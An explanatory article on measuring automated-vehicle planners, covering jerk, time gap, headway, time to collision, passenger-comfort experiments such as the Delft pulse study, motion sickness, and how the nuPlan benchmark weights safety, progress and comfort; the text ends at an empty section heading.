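# Jerk, time headway and following distance as measures of automated-vehicle planners

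## What jerk, time headway, following distance and speed profiles measure

A planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that chooses the vehicle's path over the next few seconds and its speed along that path. In the older, modular design, perception software turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, prediction software estimates where other road users will go, the planner picks a trajectory, and control software turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Many newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning that one learned model goes from sensor data to a trajectory or straight to the controls, though the model often keeps recognisable internal parts. In their 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues count a system as end-to-end when its developers train those parts together toward the final driving task. Evaluators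 can score how the car moves under either design.

The most obvious measure of a planner is whether the car hits anything. No other measure can replace it, but it separates planners poorly because crashes are rare. Suppose one planner crashes once per million kilometres on average and another crashes twice. If each drives 100,000 km, there is about a 74% chance that neither crashes, and the test would then show no difference between them.

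Road-safety researchers had the same problem with human drivers. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) traces the usual solution to General Motors, which in 1968 popularised the study of traffic conflicts (roughly, near misses) as well as accidents. A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that stands in for crash risk and can be measured without waiting for a crash. One example is the time gap to the car ahead, with a shorter gap indicating more risk.

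Collision scores distinguish planners poorly even in simulation, where evaluators can stage as many dangerous scenes as they like. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight planners that had published results on two benchmarks: NAVSIM, which scores a planned four-second trajectory against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, which has a planner drive short routes in the CARLA simulator. All eight had NAVSIM collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, a range too narrow to separate them well. The rank correlation between that score and the Bench2Drive driving score was only 0.45, against 0.83 for NAVSIM's score for progress along the route. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came fifth in Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. Eight planners is a small sample, though, and the driving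 score depends partly on how much of the route the car completed, which favors the progress score in this comparison.

A planner can also avoid every collision but follow too closely. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) examines a speed controller that, in simulation, followed human-driven cars without hitting them. At high speed it kept only a short distance, which the safety criterion allowed because it was based on distance and not speed. The researchers judged this undesirable because it left the car less time to respond to surprises, and they rewrote the criterion in terms of time. A planner that brakes hard for shadows or drives at walking pace would pass a collision count too.

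### Speed, acceleration and jerk

Speed is the rate at which position changes, acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The units are metres per second (m/s), m/s² and m/s³. If a car moving at a steady speed starts to brake and its braking builds up to 3 m/s² over one second, the jerk is 3 m/s³ in size. If the braking builds up over 0.3 seconds, the jerk is 10 m/s³. The car ends up braking equally hard, but the quicker build-up throws the passengers forward before their muscles can tense.

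Engineers split acceleration and jerk by direction. The longitudinal part acts along the car and comes from the throttle and brakes, while the lateral part acts across it and comes from turning. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2026) computes longitudinal acceleration as the change in speed between two time steps divided by the length of the step. It computes lateral acceleration as speed multiplied by yaw rate, which is how fast the car's heading turns, in radians per second. Jerk in either direction is the change in that acceleration from one step to the next, divided by the length of the step. A car at a constant 10 m/s whose heading turns at 0.2 radians per second has no longitudinal acceleration and a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². The lateral jerk averages 1 m/s³ if the planner takes two seconds to steer into that curve, and 4 m/s³ if it takes half a second.

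A ten-minute drive produces thousands of jerk values, which an evaluator has to summarize. Peak jerk is the largest absolute value. Root-mean-square jerk is the square root of the mean of the squared values. Squaring gives large values more weight and stops positive and negative jerk from cancelling out. *Rigid Communication Topologies* (2024), on convoys of connected vehicles, measures comfort by averaging squared acceleration and squared jerk, without taking the square root.

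Two drives can have the same root-mean-square jerk but very different peak jerk. Suppose a 100-second drive has no jerk except for one second at 8 m/s³. Its peak jerk is 8 m/s³ and its root-mean-square jerk is √(64/100) = 0.8 m/s³. A car that shudders throughout the drive, with jerk constant at 0.8 m/s³ in magnitude, has the same root-mean-square jerk and a tenth of the peak. If the first car then sits in a queue for five minutes, its root-mean-square jerk falls by half, to 0.4 m/s³, although the ride was no more comfortable. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that evaluators typically report either the maximum or the share of time beyond a comfort limit. Westhofen and colleagues see no grounds yet for calling any one way of summarizing a measure over time the best.

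Comparing jerk figures across studies is risky, because evaluators usually compute jerk from logged positions or speeds, and each round of differencing magnifies the measurement error. In *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) analysed this effect for NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks from cameras above US highways. If positions are recorded at intervals of Δt with independent random errors of variance σ², the error variance is σ²/(2Δt²) for speed and 6σ²/Δt⁴ for acceleration. Extending the calculation to jerk gives 2.5σ²/Δt⁶. At ten samples a second, a typical position error of 1 cm therefore produces typical errors of about 0.07 m/s in speed, 2.4 m/s² in acceleration and 16 m/s³ in jerk. Sampling twice as often makes the jerk error eight times larger. Real data can be this noisy. In the earliest NGSIM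 release, two-thirds of the accelerations lay beyond ±3 m/s², and one driver appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second.

Evaluators therefore smooth the data, and the results depend on how they do it. Thiemann and colleagues used smoothing widths of 0.5 seconds for positions, 1 second for speeds and 4 seconds for accelerations. The 4-second filter would also flatten most of a real one-second burst of braking. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) used less smoothing. It averaged GPS positions and speeds, logged ten times a second, over a one-second window, then checked what share of the resulting jerk values looked anomalous. *Second-order models and traffic data from mobile sensors* (2012) applied two smoothing methods to the same data. The results differed more for acceleration than for speed, and most for jerk. The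 raw jerk fluctuated so much that the paper left it out of the graph.

A peak jerk value is close to meaningless without its sampling rate and filter. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort code assumed ten samples a second when the simulator logs twenty, which made every jerk value wrong by a factor of two. The code also smoothed over only seven samples, a much shorter window than the one that goes with its comfort limits, so noise remained in the jerk values.

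### Following distance, time gap, headway and time to collision

Following distance, or the gap, is the distance between two cars, measured from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. If a data set records each car's front-bumper position, the gap is the difference between the two positions minus the leader's length. Dividing the gap by the follower's speed gives the time gap, which is how long the follower, at its present speed, would take to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now.

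In the strict sense, time headway is the time between the front edges of two consecutive vehicles passing the same location (*Fundamental theorems of traffic flow*, 2022). It is longer than the time gap because it includes the time the leader's length takes to pass, which *Traffic Flow Theory* calls "occupancy time". If the follower holds its speed, the headway is the distance gap plus the leader's length, divided by the follower's speed.

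Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and heading. When one car follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) gives this formula and applies it only when the follower is faster.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 24 m behind a leader 4.5 m long, and is closing at 4 m/s. Then:

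- time gap = 24 / 20 = 1.2 s
- time headway = (24 + 4.5) / 20 ≈ 1.43 s
- TTC = 24 / 4 = 6 s

If the leader is also travelling at 20 m/s, the gap is still 24 m and the time gap is still 1.2 s, but the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) uses the inverse of TTC, closing speed divided by gap, so that a larger number means a higher risk. In the example, the inverse TTC falls smoothly from about 0.17 per second to zero as the speeds converge.

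An infinite TTC does not make the follower safe. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower carries on for one second before reacting, the gap shrinks from 24 m to 21 m, the closing speed rises to 6 m/s, and the TTC drops from infinity to 3.5 seconds. Had the follower started only 12 m back, the TTC at that moment would be 1.5 seconds. Until the leader braked, TTC was infinite in both cases, and only the gap and the time gap differed. This is a good reason for traffic rules to use following times. Westhofen and colleagues note that regulators in several countries use time headway in their recommendations and as a threshold for fines. On German motorways the threshold is 0.9 seconds, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* sets its own boundary between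 safe and unsafe at 0.4 seconds, because that was the shortest headway in its driving data. The distance a follower needs also depends on reaction time and braking ability, which the safe-distance formulas in safety rules take into account.

Authors often write "time headway" when they mean the time gap. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* defines headway from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next, which is a time gap. Liu and colleagues use both names for the same threshold and then give a front-to-front formula. The engineering standards body SAE published *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023), a recommended practice meant to make results from different studies comparable. According to a summary of it on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, many crash-avoidance studies wrongly use "headway"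 for the gap, and for a tractor-trailer the difference is 55 feet (about 17 m). Behind a truck that long, the follower in the example would have a headway of about 2 seconds and a time gap of 1.2 seconds. Anyone who mistook the headway for the time gap would overestimate the planner's margin by about 70%.

TTC is often infinite at junctions, even when two cars are on crossing paths, because a simple constant-speed forecast rarely puts both at exactly the same point at the same instant. Westhofen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections. There is also no agreed threshold for danger. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* cites thresholds from 1 to 3 seconds in existing studies, and uses 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.75 seconds for connected automated vehicles. An evaluator can score a whole drive by, for example, its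 lowest TTC or the total time TTC is below a chosen threshold. The total time distinguishes a brief close call from prolonged danger.

### Speed profiles and progress

A speed profile is the vehicle's speed plotted against time or against distance along its path. Plotted against time, its slope is the longitudinal acceleration and the area under it is the distance covered. The profile also shows variation in speed, which an average does not. A car that holds 10 m/s and a car that spends half its time at 5 m/s and half at 15 m/s have the same average speed. Liu and colleagues measure this variation with the standard deviation of speed and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both are zero for the steady car and about 5 m/s and 50% for the other.

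Progress is how far the planner gets along its route, often as a share of the distance a reference driver covered. Evaluators need it because a planner can do well on the other measures by staying still. A stationary car has zero jerk and will never run into the car in front. Comfort limits apply to the size of a motion, so a planner that barely moves meets all of them, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) points out.

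| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and jerk | Passenger discomfort | Other traffic; whether a hard stop was necessary; whether the car went anywhere |
| Following distance and time gap | Margin if the leader brakes | How fast the gap is closing; conflicts with crossing traffic |
| TTC | Imminent conflict | Close following at matched speeds; many conflicts at junctions |
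| Speed and progress | Usefulness of the trip | Risk and discomfort along the way |
| Collisions | Actual failure | Near misses, harshness and excessive caution |

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

All of these numbers also depend on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop evaluation, the planner receives a recorded scene and produces a plan, which the evaluator compares with what the human driver did or checks against rules. The plan has no effect on what the planner sees next. In closed-loop evaluation, usually in a simulator, the car carries out the planner's decisions, which change the situation the planner faces next. A planner that drifts slightly toward the kerb in an open-loop test is a few centimetres less accurate, but it starts the next scene back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, it continues from where it drifted to, a position that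 may be rare in its training data, and small errors can build up into a crash.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared the average distance between the planned and human paths with the closed-loop driving score for seven planners and found no significant correlation. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-lowest driving score. Open-loop tests are still popular because they are quick, repeatable and use real recordings, while a closed-loop result depends on how realistic the simulator is. NAVSIM falls between the two because it rolls the plan forward for four seconds, but the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements and does not react. If a planner brakes harder than the original driver did, the recorded car behind it will not slow down, so a time gap measured there partly reflects the recording. In a test that does not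 carry out the plan, jerk can be calculated only from the accelerations the planner commands, whereas Rothenhäusler et al. judge comfort on the accelerations the car actually reaches. Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any strong claim about a planner with at least one score from real recordings and one from a closed loop in which other traffic reacts.

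## A Delft experiment on whether passengers mind jerk or acceleration

Evaluators mark planners down for both jerk and acceleration because they assume that passengers dislike both. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. They moved people around in a driving simulator and asked how uncomfortable each movement was. Stronger acceleration felt worse to nearly everyone, but higher jerk felt slightly better on average.

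### The pulses and the ratings

The simulator was the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a motorised platform. The participants were 23 university staff and students with an average age of 29. Each sat in the driver's seat with their eyes closed and their hands in their lap, and went through 136 short movements, or pulses, in random order.

In each pulse, the platform accelerated one way and then equally hard the other way, so it ended at rest. Some pulses followed a sine curve, a(t) = A sin(2πft), where A is the peak acceleration and f the frequency, so each lasted 1/f seconds. The others were triangular, with acceleration rising and falling in straight lines. The researchers planned to combine six peak accelerations, from 0.4 to 2 m/s², with six peak jerks, from 0.5 to 15 m/s³. But the platform could move only about half a metre from its centre and reach only 0.81 m/s, which ruled out strong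 pulses that build up slowly and every pulse at the lowest jerk. That left 15 sine pulses and 19 triangular ones. Each participant felt all 34 in four directions (forward, backward, left and right), for a total of 136 pulses.

Participants first felt an average pulse three times and learned to call its discomfort 100. A pulse twice as uncomfortable would be 200, and a pulse half as uncomfortable 50. People use such scales differently, so at the end each participant also gave a number to each of seven labels, from "excellent" through "so-so" to "terrible". The researchers fitted a curve for each person, rating = a × nᵇ, where n is the label's position from 1 to 7. They then used the curve in reverse to convert that person's ratings to a common scale from 1 ("excellent") to 7 ("terrible").

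### What the participants minded

Higher peak acceleration increased discomfort for 22 of the 23 participants. In a model fitted to all participants' ratings together, its coefficient was 2.297, so an extra 1 m/s² in a forward sine pulse moved the rating about 2.3 steps toward "terrible". The coefficient for jerk was −0.052 per m/s³. These coefficients have different units, so a fairer comparison uses the range of each quantity that participants felt. Going from the weakest acceleration to the strongest added about 3.7 steps of discomfort, while raising jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ reduced it by about 0.7 steps.

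Although the average effect was small, twelve participants rated higher jerk as more comfortable, six rated it as less comfortable, and the other five showed no clear effect. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the split. A second analysis, which used the order of the labels but not the distances between them, found an effect of jerk in 13 people, 11 of whom were more comfortable with higher jerk.

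De Winkel and colleagues used the second analysis to estimate the highest peak acceleration that would still receive each label. The figures below are in m/s² and apply to sine pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

| Rating | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
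| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The researchers suggest the "so-so" figure as a limit for acceptable acceleration. They had expected people to tolerate sideways motion less because the seat supports the body less in that direction. The forward and backward figures differ only slightly, perhaps because every pulse reversed halfway through, so a "forward" pulse also included a backward push. The accelerations at which forward and backward motion becomes "terrible" are extrapolations, since no pulse exceeded 2 m/s².

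### Why higher jerk might have felt better

The most likely explanation is that high-jerk pulses were shorter. The peak jerk of a sine pulse is J = 2πfA, where f is the frequency and A is the peak acceleration, so the pulse lasts 2πA/J seconds. At a fixed peak acceleration, doubling the jerk halves the duration. A pulse with a peak of 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds at a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 seconds at 15 m/s³. The experiment could not distinguish a preference for high jerk from a preference for short pulses. Some participants said afterwards that the high-jerk pulses were so brief that the discomfort was negligible, while others said that the stronger kick was worse.

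Participants also found triangular pulses more comfortable than sine pulses with the same peak acceleration (A) and peak jerk (J). Duration could explain this result too, because a triangular pulse lasts 4A/J seconds, 36% less than the matching sine pulse.

In a real stop, higher jerk does not bring the same relief, because it shortens the braking only slightly. Suppose a car brakes from 10 m/s at a peak of 2 m/s², with the braking building up and fading at the same rate. The stop takes 6 seconds at a jerk of 2 m/s³ and 5.2 seconds at 10 m/s³, so five times the jerk spares the passenger only 0.8 seconds of braking. No pulse in the experiment resembled either stop, because the platform's limits meant that the longest pulse at 2 m/s² lasted one second, including the push in each direction. A developer who used the negative coefficient to justify more abrupt braking would be applying it to a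 manoeuvre that nobody rated.

The researchers also left out block-shaped pulses, in which acceleration jumps almost at once to its full value, as it can when a car brakes abruptly. They say they cannot rule out that higher jerk makes discomfort worse. Participants also had their eyes closed, and they said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself. A passenger who can see a red light can prepare for the braking. The experiment is therefore good evidence that acceleration matters and that a brief jerk can be harmless, but poor evidence about the jerk of a hard stop.

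### Older limits, and what filtering does to them

De Winkel and colleagues cite Hoberock's 1976 survey of public-transport studies, in which he judged steady accelerations of 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² probably acceptable and jerks above 2.94 m/s³ unlikely to be acceptable. The acceleration range fits the Delft "so-so" point well, but many of the Delft pulses went far beyond the jerk limit, and the higher jerk did not make them feel worse.

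Swedish rail research produced even stricter limits. In Förstberg's 2000 study of sideways motion in trains, 20% of passengers reported discomfort at an acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³, and 50% did at 1.18 m/s² and 0.6 m/s³. Those jerk values were filtered, though, and a different pair of filters lowered the acceleration limit to 0.52 m/s² and raised the jerk limit to 1.18 m/s³, even though what the passengers had felt was the same.

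A filter can change a jerk limit this much because jerk is concentrated in the fast part of a movement, which smoothing removes. An earlier Swedish study, by Andersson and Nilstam in 1984, passed jerk through a low-pass filter at 0.3 Hz, which weakens anything faster than about one cycle every three seconds. A simple filter of that kind reduces a jerk that swings once a second to 29% of its size, so if a passenger feels 2 m/s³, the data show about 0.6 m/s³. Averaging has a similar effect. If an evaluator averages acceleration over one second before computing jerk, braking that goes from zero to 3 m/s² can't register more than 3 m/s³, even if it happens in a tenth of a second. Feng and colleagues smoothed their data over one second when they measured everyday driving in 2017, and found that 99% of jerks were below 2.6 m/s³. De Winkel and colleagues suspected that such smoothing had hidden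 uncomfortable jerks, so they tested up to 15 m/s³.

A limit set on filtered jerk is therefore valid only for jerk filtered in the same way. Raw jerk from a simulator would exceed the Swedish limits on almost any drive.

ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control that works down to a standstill, caps braking at 3.5 to 5 m/s² and the jerk during braking at 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed. De Winkel and colleagues note that the standard gives no empirical grounds for these values. The Delft participants would have called a pulse "terrible" well below even the lower braking cap, so a system can comply with the standard and still be very uncomfortable.

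ISO 2631, the standard for human exposure to vibration, includes a method for calculating comfort. It filters acceleration to give more weight to the frequencies people are most sensitive to, then takes the root mean square. For the typical participant, this method accounted for only 24% of the variation in ratings of the Delft pulses, against 75% for the researchers' own model, which used peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape. A separate part of ISO 2631, designed to predict spinal injury from shocks, did much better at 61%, because it responds mainly to the largest peaks. The vibration method also predicted that discomfort would rise with frequency, but the discomfort ratings fell. Averaging was part of the problem, since the researchers' own model dropped from 75% to 57% when they replaced peak acceleration with root-mean-square acceleration.

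Researchers still apply the vibration method to single manoeuvres. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) uses it to rate an automated car's motion over the three seconds before a collision would have occurred, and gets 0.53 m/s² for swerving. The paper calls the standard's discomfort ranges indicative because it calculated the vehicle's horizontal acceleration, not the vibration at the passenger's seat. The Delft result is another reason for caution, since three seconds of swerving is much more like a pulse than sustained vibration.

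### Passengers who could see the road

*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a University of Leeds study, comes closest to confirming the jerk result. In a moving simulator with a wide view of a simulated British road, 24 people rated three automated driving styles on each stretch of the route, from −5 to +5. A one-standard-deviation increase in peak longitudinal jerk on a stretch went with a comfort rating 0.34 points higher, while the same increase in peak lateral acceleration went with a rating 0.93 points lower. Peak longitudinal acceleration had no clear effect, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a winding route with no sudden braking.

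The sign for jerk was still positive when participants had their eyes open, but this test has the same gap as the Delft test. It is also less direct, because participants rated whole stretches of road and the three driving styles differed in many ways at once. Peng and colleagues left lateral jerk out of the model because it was almost inseparable from yaw acceleration, the rate at which the car's turning speeds up or slows down. Yaw acceleration was associated with lower comfort, so lateral jerk may well be unpleasant even if longitudinal jerk was not.

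Other research points against the Delft finding. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Bellem and colleagues in which jerk affected comfort even more than acceleration did. In a later simulator study by Bellem's group, passengers disliked braking that began with a rapid jerk lasting two seconds. Müller and colleagues (2013) found that people can detect low levels of jerk, with an average threshold of 0.53 m/s³, though people may notice jerk without minding it.

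Horn and colleagues ran their own test with 36 people in an automated Volkswagen Golf on a German test track. One braking profile built up to 1 m/s² in a single step, with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³. Another, modelled on a chauffeur who released the accelerator before braking, began with a higher jerk of 1 m/s³, held 0.5 m/s² for two seconds and then rose gently to 1 m/s². A third began the same way but rose to 1.5 m/s². All three averaged more than 6 out of 7 for comfort, with no significant difference between them. Participants most often ranked the gentler chauffeur profile first. It was clearly ahead of the stronger one, but its lead over the single-step profile could have been due to chance.

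The higher initial jerk did no visible harm there, but it lasted only about half a second, against 1.7 seconds for the jerk of the single-step profile. Together with Bellem's two-second jerk, this fits a conjecture by Peng and colleagues that a high jerk is tolerable if it is short and becomes unpleasant if it goes on. The conjecture remains untested because none of these experiments changed jerk while holding acceleration and duration fixed. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*, by Guo, Kedia and colleagues (2026), is a test plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for recording acceleration, jerk and braking duration together in repeatable stops from a range of speeds and distances. Adding passenger ratings could help to separate their effects on comfort.

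The real-car studies also cast doubt on the Delft thresholds as absolute limits. Horn's passengers were happy with braking at 1.5 m/s², which the Delft table puts in the "bad" range. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026), 41 people rode in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². The passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly.

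The discrepancy is larger for sideways motion. In *Optimal Lateral Acceleration for Different Levels of Automated Driving*, 28 people on a test track often rated curves taken at 2 m/s² "too slow" and curves at 4 m/s² "too fast". The more balanced choice was 3 m/s², three times the Delft "so-so" point. Ordinary drivers also corner this hard. Zheng, Shyrokau and Keviczky (2021), in *Comfort and Time Efficiency*, analysed recordings from five roundabouts and found average peak lateral accelerations between 1.55 and 3.80 m/s², depending on the exit taken.

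The questions differed, since "too slow" describes the driving and "terrible" describes a sensation. But passengers also seem to tolerate acceleration better when they can see the reason for it. Seeing the road may not fully explain this, because in Horn's study a smartphone game that kept people's eyes off the road had no significant effect on comfort, although all the braking was gentle. In the test-track experiment on sideways acceleration, passengers occupied with another task more readily judged the stronger cornering too fast.

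Comfort also depends on the surroundings. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), a pedestrian did not affect the 32 participants' comfort when the car drove calmly, but they were least comfortable when it drove more dynamically with a pedestrian present. Following another car closely can also make passengers uneasy, even without jerk. The Delft figures are best used to rank motions (sideways worse than forward, strong worse than weak), not to set pass/fail limits.

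### Human drivers against a comfort-minimising planner

If acceleration is the main source of discomfort, a planner can aim to reduce it directly. Zheng, Shyrokau and Keviczky (2023), in *Comfort-oriented driving*, measured how much human driving could be improved. They asked 16 people to drive a Hyundai Kona off a motorway near Woerden and through two roundabouts and the bends between them, both smoothly and fast. Most knew the road. The researchers kept the 14 runs in which the driver apparently did not have to give way.

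For each run they computed a plan that minimised

∫(aₓ² + aᵧ²) dt + W × T

where aₓ and aᵧ are the longitudinal and lateral accelerations, T is the travel time and W sets how much time matters. The integral is the "acceleration energy". It is a total and not an average, so adding quiet minutes does not lower it. The researchers adjusted W until the plan took about as long as the human had, which was 76.5 seconds on average.

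At equal travel time, the human drivers produced 23.5% more acceleration energy than the planner. Because this measure squares acceleration, their root-mean-square acceleration was about 11% higher. These experienced drivers on a familiar road were therefore fairly close to the optimum. They braked earlier than the planner before the first roundabout, where they could not see who was coming, and then drove around it faster.

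The comparison favours the planner. Its plan existed only on a computer, with perfect control and a flawless road surface, whereas the drivers slowed for a damaged stretch and had to be ready for traffic. A planner in a real car would lose some of the 23.5%. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about comfort limits derived from human driving, because passengers might prefer a smoother ride than drivers give them. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe such limits as the basis for the thresholds in common benchmarks.

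### Motion sickness

The humans did much worse on a second measure, which filtered the accelerations to emphasise the slow motion that causes nausea. Zheng and colleagues compared them with a planner that minimised the filtered energy. On average the humans produced 70.2% more of this energy than the planner, and even the best of them produced 20% more. One probable reason is that drivers seldom get sick from their own driving, so they do not notice the habits that sicken passengers.

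Unlike the discomfort of a jolt, motion sickness builds up over minutes, so a rating given straight after a one-second pulse cannot capture it. It arises when the balance organs and the eyes sense different motion. In *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving*, participants watched videos behind curtains for 30 minutes while professional drivers repeated a 7-km loop, and they rated their sickness every two minutes. The problem may grow with automation, because people who no longer have to drive will read or work, and Harmankaya, Brietzke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient Motion Sickness Assessment* that such activities provoke sickness. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, estimates that up to 60% of automated-vehicle occupants could be affected.

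Jerk is a poor measure of the risk of nausea. If a car's acceleration oscillates between +1 and −1 m/s² once per second, peak jerk is 6.3 m/s³. If it oscillates once every five seconds, peak jerk falls to 1.3 m/s³, but the motion is at 0.2 Hz, where it is more likely to cause nausea. A planner that stretches out its movements to reduce jerk could therefore score better while making some passengers sicker.

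The usual alternative is the motion sickness dose value, the square root of the integral of squared, frequency-weighted acceleration. Under steady conditions, it doubles when a journey becomes four times as long, whereas root-mean-square acceleration stays the same. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports both this dose and a jerk score for its planner, which had the best overall comfort although two of the alternatives had lower longitudinal jerk.

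## How the nuPlan benchmark scores a planner

Because a simulator has no passengers to ask about comfort, a benchmark's designers have to judge comfort by setting limits on the car's motion, then decide how much it should count beside safety and progress. One widely copied approach is that of nuPlan, a benchmark built by the driverless-car company Motional. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts: 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and a simulator that restarts short scenes from those recordings with a planner controlling the car.

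A scene lasts up to 15 seconds and runs at ten steps a second. At each step the planner proposes a trajectory, and a fixed controller and a simple model of the vehicle turn it into motion. nuPlan's closed-loop test scores that motion, not the proposed trajectory. In one version, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. In another, they follow a car-following rule and slow down when the planner's car gets in their way. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in both versions.

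### Multipliers and weights

The score for a scene, from 0 to 1, is

multipliers × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

where "multipliers" is the product of four terms and 16 is the sum of the weights. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the formula with this division. A planner's final score is its average over all scenes.

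| Measure | How a scene scores | Role |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects; 0.5 for one object, such as a cone; otherwise 1 | Multiplier |
| Drivable area | 0 if a corner of the car goes more than 0.3 m outside it; otherwise 1 | Multiplier |
| Driving direction | 0 for more than 6 m against the traffic within a second; 0.5 for 2 to 6 m; otherwise 1 | Multiplier |
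| Making progress | 0 below 20% of the human driver's progress; otherwise 1 | Multiplier |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s throughout; otherwise 0 | Weight 5 |
| Progress | Share of the human driver's progress, up to 1 | Weight 5 |
| Speed limit | Falls with the size and duration of any speeding | Weight 4 |
| Comfort | 1 if the car stays within every comfort limit throughout; otherwise 0 | Weight 2 |

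The thresholds come from *nuplan-devkit*, the documentation for the benchmark's software (patk, 2023). The documentation is slightly inconsistent about driving direction. Its table of weights lists a 5 for the measure, but its explanation describes it as a multiplier, as do Karnchanachari and colleagues and Dauner and colleagues.

If any multiplier is zero, the planner scores zero for the whole scene, so it cannot make up for hitting a cyclist by driving smoothly. The collision term counts only crashes that are the planner's fault under nuPlan's rules, so a planner that stops abruptly and gets hit from behind loses nothing on this term. That is reasonable when the car behind is replaying a recording and cannot react, but it means that needless hard braking usually lowers only the planner's comfort score and, to some extent, its progress score.

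nuPlan calculates the TTC in steps of 0.1 seconds and treats it as infinite if no collision would happen within three seconds. The calculation leaves out vehicles behind the car, and it includes vehicles alongside only when the car is between lanes or in an intersection.

The speed-limit term is less strict, and equals 1 minus the average excess speed divided by 2.23 m/s (5 mph), with a minimum of zero. A car that drives 1 m/s over the limit for an entire scene scores 0.55 on this term, which lowers its total score by 0.11. A single breach of a comfort limit lowers the total slightly more, by 2/16 or 0.125.

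### The comfort limits

A scene passes on comfort only if the car stays within all of these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² either way |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s either way |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² either way |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ either way |
| Total jerk (longitudinal and lateral combined) | 8.37 m/s³ |

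According to patk, the limits came from an examination of human driving. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used the same values for another Motional project, a planner that learned from recordings how human drivers weigh one trajectory against another. They report adjusting their thresholds after seeing what worked on the Las Vegas Strip, so the limits reflect engineering judgement as well as human driving.

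The comfort limits are also loose. The Delft participants would have called a forward pulse of 2.40 m/s² "terrible", and the lateral limit is well above the 3 m/s² that passengers on a test track preferred in curves. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own recordings, 99% of scenes passed, so a planner that fails on comfort has done something human drivers rarely do in 15 seconds. Passengers may still find a ride that passes uncomfortable.

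Like the Swedish rail limits, nuPlan's jerk limits are valid only with their own smoothing method. At ten samples a second, a 1 m/s² change in acceleration between consecutive samples gives a raw jerk of 10 m/s³, more than twice the longitudinal limit. patk's description of the metrics lists the limits but not the smoothing windows, so anyone using the limits in another simulator would also need to copy the smoothing from the code.

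A related problem arose when Phan-Minh and colleagues placed the car directly on its planned path every 0.2 seconds, without a controller or a model of the vehicle. This sometimes produced jerk that a real car would not have had. They treat their planner's comfort score of 0.83 as a lower bound on its comfort on the road.

### Should comfort be pass or fail?

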